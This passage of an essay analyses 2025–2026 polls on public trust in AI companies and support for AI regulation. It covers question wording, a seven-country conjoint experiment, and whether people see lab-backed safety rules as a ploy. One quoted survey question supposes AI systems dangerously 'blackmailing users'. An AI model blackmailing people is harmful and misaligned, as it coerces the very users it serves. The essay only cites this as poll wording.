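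Pew did its fieldwork before the break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, came after both. It reports that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and 24 percent had some or a lot. The two polls differ too much for the gap between Quinnipiac's combined 74 percent and Pew's 59 percent to show that trust collapsed over the summer. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders, who may be less popular than their companies, and Pew offered "not sure" as an answer.

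The polling company Gallup asks about businesses that use AI, a group that includes banks with chatbots as well as the labs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still somewhat above the 2023 and 2024 figures. Among people under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent.

Distrust of large institutions is common. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 20 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 17 percent each for newspapers and big business and 9 percent for Congress. Low trust in AI developers therefore can't all be a reaction to what they have said about safety.

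Whether people trust the companies or the government less depends on the question. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net scores for trust to use AI responsibly, where a negative score means more people distrust an institution than trust it. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18, and the federal government scored lower than AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the opposite order, from an October survey of 2,980 people by researchers at the University of Southern California. In that survey, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest in developing data centres, against 59 percent for the national government. The companies may have done so badly because data centres are a local grievance in many places. All of these results fit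 Amodei's remark in August that people suspect both companies and governments of cheating them.

### Trusting the product and trusting its maker

Someone can trust a chatbot to explain a recipe without trusting its developer to behave well. Headlines about "trust in AI" often mix these two kinds of trust.

Trust in the systems varies widely by task. In a survey of 1,099 American citizens in spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32 percent to make unbiased decisions, and 23 percent to make ethical ones. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, a similar 31 percent trusted AI fully or somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

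People also use products from companies they don't trust, so a lab's growing number of customers isn't evidence that the public trusts it with decisions about safety. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of adults said they had used a chatbot. By February 2026 about half said they use one, though Pew changed the wording slightly, so the rise is approximate. Confidence in the companies stayed the same over that period. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in which 50 percent of Americans called AI good for them personally but only 42 percent called it good for society.

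### How the wording changes the answer

Americans favour rules for AI in every survey described here, but the margin depends on the alternative pollsters offer. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, asked whether people wanted more regulation or less. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) set strict regulation against innovation.

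| Survey | For rules | Against rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 86%: support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 9%: oppose it |
| Vigers and Lall | 80%: maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slows | 9%: develop AI as fast as possible, even if this means fewer rules |
| Navigator Research | 66%: more regulation | 12%: less regulation |
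| Rutgers University | 59%: strict regulation because of potential risks | 25%: minimal regulation to promote innovation |

The Gallup question in the second row asks about maintaining rules, which makes it sound as if the country already has them and might lose them. It also adds data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Quinnipiac describes the standards as "independent", a word with positive connotations. The Rutgers question gives a reason for each side and specifies strict rules, and support is much lower. None of the four questions mentions the main complaint of open-source advocates, that small developers might be unable to afford to comply with the rules, and including it might change the answers.

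Even small differences in the answers a survey offers can affect its results. In Pew's February survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 16 percent were unsure. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 percent said too fast and 27 percent said about right. Almost everyone in that poll gave an opinion. Without a "not sure" option, many people who would have chosen it may pick the middle answer.

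The timing of a survey may matter as well as its wording. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of Americans thought in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the October survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin describe, the figure was 76 percent. The two surveys used different panels, so part of the difference may not be due to the events of the summer. Navigator's figures are safer to compare because they come from one pollster, and they show support for more regulation rising six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

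Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they choose questions that help their campaigns. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against large technology companies, asked 2,000 people in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The next question in the published results is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about nuclear weapons. In December, Demand Progress (2025) told Democratic voters that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it, so the answers must partly measure what Democrats think of Trump.

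The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults support an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30 percent chose to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. The surveys are a year apart, but the same person could sincerely support a pause when asked about it alone and prefer a milder option from a list. A newspaper could describe that person as wanting AI stopped or slowed, depending on which survey it cited.

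Voters who distrust technology executives don't always support a particular remedy, even in a campaigner's poll. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, lists a 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In that survey, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 percent would support a federal agency to regulate AI.

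### An experiment in seven countries

In ordinary surveys, people can ask for safety, innovation and low prices all at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between packages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

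Each person saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. A proposal had three features, and a computer chose each at random:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply at either the national or the international level.

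For example, a person might choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Each person made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features were assigned at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to be international. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the purpose must have been the reason.

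Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by about 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 percent to 44. That understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs. These figures imply that when the purposes differed, respondents chose safety about 61 percent of the time. They preferred governments over firms, and international over national rules, by only 3 points each.

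The results differed a good deal by country. In the table, support for regulation is the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The other columns are in percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
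| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5.6 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

Chinese respondents supported regulation most. They hardly cared whether its purpose was safety or innovation, but they strongly preferred government rather than firms to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that the slight Chinese preference for safety could be due to chance. The Indian preference for safety could be too, by the same 5 percent standard, although their main text doesn't mention it. Both preferences become clearer without the survey weights, which in India count a few less-educated people very heavily. The Indian and South African preferences about who should write the rules could also be due to chance.

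In the workplace questions, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. On average, people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. These results don't support the idea that people want governments to take over from the companies entirely. People with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety and a stronger one for government authority than people with none of these. Officials and lobbyists mostly come from the first group, so the arguments they hear from one another may be a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

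The experiment is limited as evidence in the dispute over the labs. "Safety" is an attractive word, and in this survey it covered lost jobs, biased policing and autonomous weapons, not a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. The respondents came from online panels of volunteers, which the researchers balanced by age, gender and education. Thirty-nine percent failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, though excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

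### Whether distrust goes with wanting more rules

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much confidence they had in technology companies, and found no significant link between their answers and their support for regulation. Distrust of companies might have increased support by making people want regulation, or reduced it by making them suspicious of regulation.

Its supplementary tables mostly confirm this. The main analysis compares people who are alike in age, income, country, perceived risk from AI and several other respects. Those with high trust in technology firms scored 0.133 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than those with low trust. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.080. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, and this one is 1.7 times, so the paper describes its main result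 correctly.

A second analysis measured only whether a person agreed at all that AI requires regulation. The estimate was 0.262 with a standard error of 0.116, which means the odds of agreeing were about 30 percent higher for people who trusted the firms. The supplement describes the two analyses as consistent, but only the second result was significant at the 5 percent level. According to the table's note, one star marks significance at that level, but the printed stars fit a 10 percent threshold, so a reader who relied on the note would think both results were significant at 5 percent.

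In both analyses, people who trusted technology firms supported regulation slightly more. Seeing AI as a high risk raised support by 0.634 points, almost five times as much as trusting technology firms did.

Holding perceived risk constant could have hidden a real effect if people who distrust the companies want regulation because they see more danger in AI. But even with nothing held constant, the correlation between trust in technology firms and support for regulation is only 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The many careless answers could also have hidden an effect, because they pull correlations toward zero.

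A result near zero could also come from two groups that cancel each other out. Among people who distrust the companies, some may want the government to restrain them, while others may expect the companies to end up writing the rules. The analysis also combines seven countries, so a link in the United States could disappear if people elsewhere leaned the other way. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a "key predictor" of wanting regulation in the United States, based on their October survey. They give no figure for the strength of that link, but the differences between parties are consistent with it. Republicans trusted the companies slightly more than other Americans did, and 68 percent of them said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 86 percent of Democrats. Party loyalty could explain both differences.

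Distrust seems to affect whom people want to write the rules. In the seven-country experiment, people with little trust in technology companies preferred government over firms more strongly than people with high trust did, though even the high-trust group leaned slightly toward government. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones.

### Do people think safety rules are a ploy?

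Quinnipiac's figures show that at least four in five Americans who distrust the leaders of AI companies support independent safety standards. Only 14 percent of Americans did not support the standards, so even if all of them distrusted the leaders, at least 60 percent of Americans must both distrust the leaders and support the standards. If distrust of AI companies meant that people saw safety rules as a trick, many of those who distrust the companies should reject the rules, but the figures rule that out for independent safety standards.

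One teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that the country was "going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She blamed the president for opposing regulation, so she saw the lack of rules as the suspicious outcome.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, published in July. Of those surveyed, 43 percent thought that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. These answers are more direct evidence of what people think of the labs' own proposals than support for independent standards is.

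That supports the critics, since suspicion of the industry's motives was almost five times as common as confidence in them. But 89 percent of the same respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. By the same arithmetic, at least 74 percent of the people who thought industry-drafted rules were self-serving also wanted independent reviews, and more than half wanted the government to have the power to block. Most people who distrust the companies' proposals therefore want the kind of rule that Amodei has asked for.

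The Verasight result also doesn't show how people thought the companies would benefit. Someone who says that industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies may mean that the rules would crush smaller competitors, as Sacks and the open-source advocates argue, or that they would be too weak to restrain the companies, as AI Now and other critics on the left argue. The second reading seems more natural for people who want government reviews, but the figures can't confirm it.

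None of these surveys directly measures how many people think a lab exaggerates danger to get a law that hurts its competitors. A pollster could describe a particular bill, ask why Anthropic supports it, and let respondents choose among fear of the technology, a wish to burden competitors, a wish to look responsible, and no opinion. It would be even more useful to tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that Anthropic supports the bill, then compare support for the bill in the two halves. If support were lower among those told of the endorsement, the suspicion would be affecting their opinion of the bill as well as of the company.

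### What people might say about open weights

All these results concern AI in general or the companies that make it, and they reveal very little about attitudes to open-weight models. Supporters of restrictions can't assume that people who want AI regulated also want to stop developers from publishing their weights, and opponents can't take distrust of large AI companies as a preference for free models that nobody controls.

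Many people would probably have no settled view. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to have an opinion on whether Moonshot should publish its weights. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked three easy questions about AI. In one, respondents had to pick the AI company from Anthropic, the shipping company Maersk, the mining company Rio Tinto and the insurer Allianz. Fewer than a quarter got all three questions right. In Pew's February survey, 13 percent of Americans had heard nothing at all about chatbots, and only 6 percent used Anthropic's Claude.

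A pollster would have to explain to respondents what an open-weight model is, and the explanation could easily decide their answers. One pollster might ask whether companies should be free to publish powerful AI that criminals can copy and nobody can withdraw. Another might ask whether the government should stop universities and small businesses from using free AI on their own computers. Both questions describe the same policy accurately. An honest pollster would put each version to half the sample, offer "not sure" as an answer, and publish the difference between the results.
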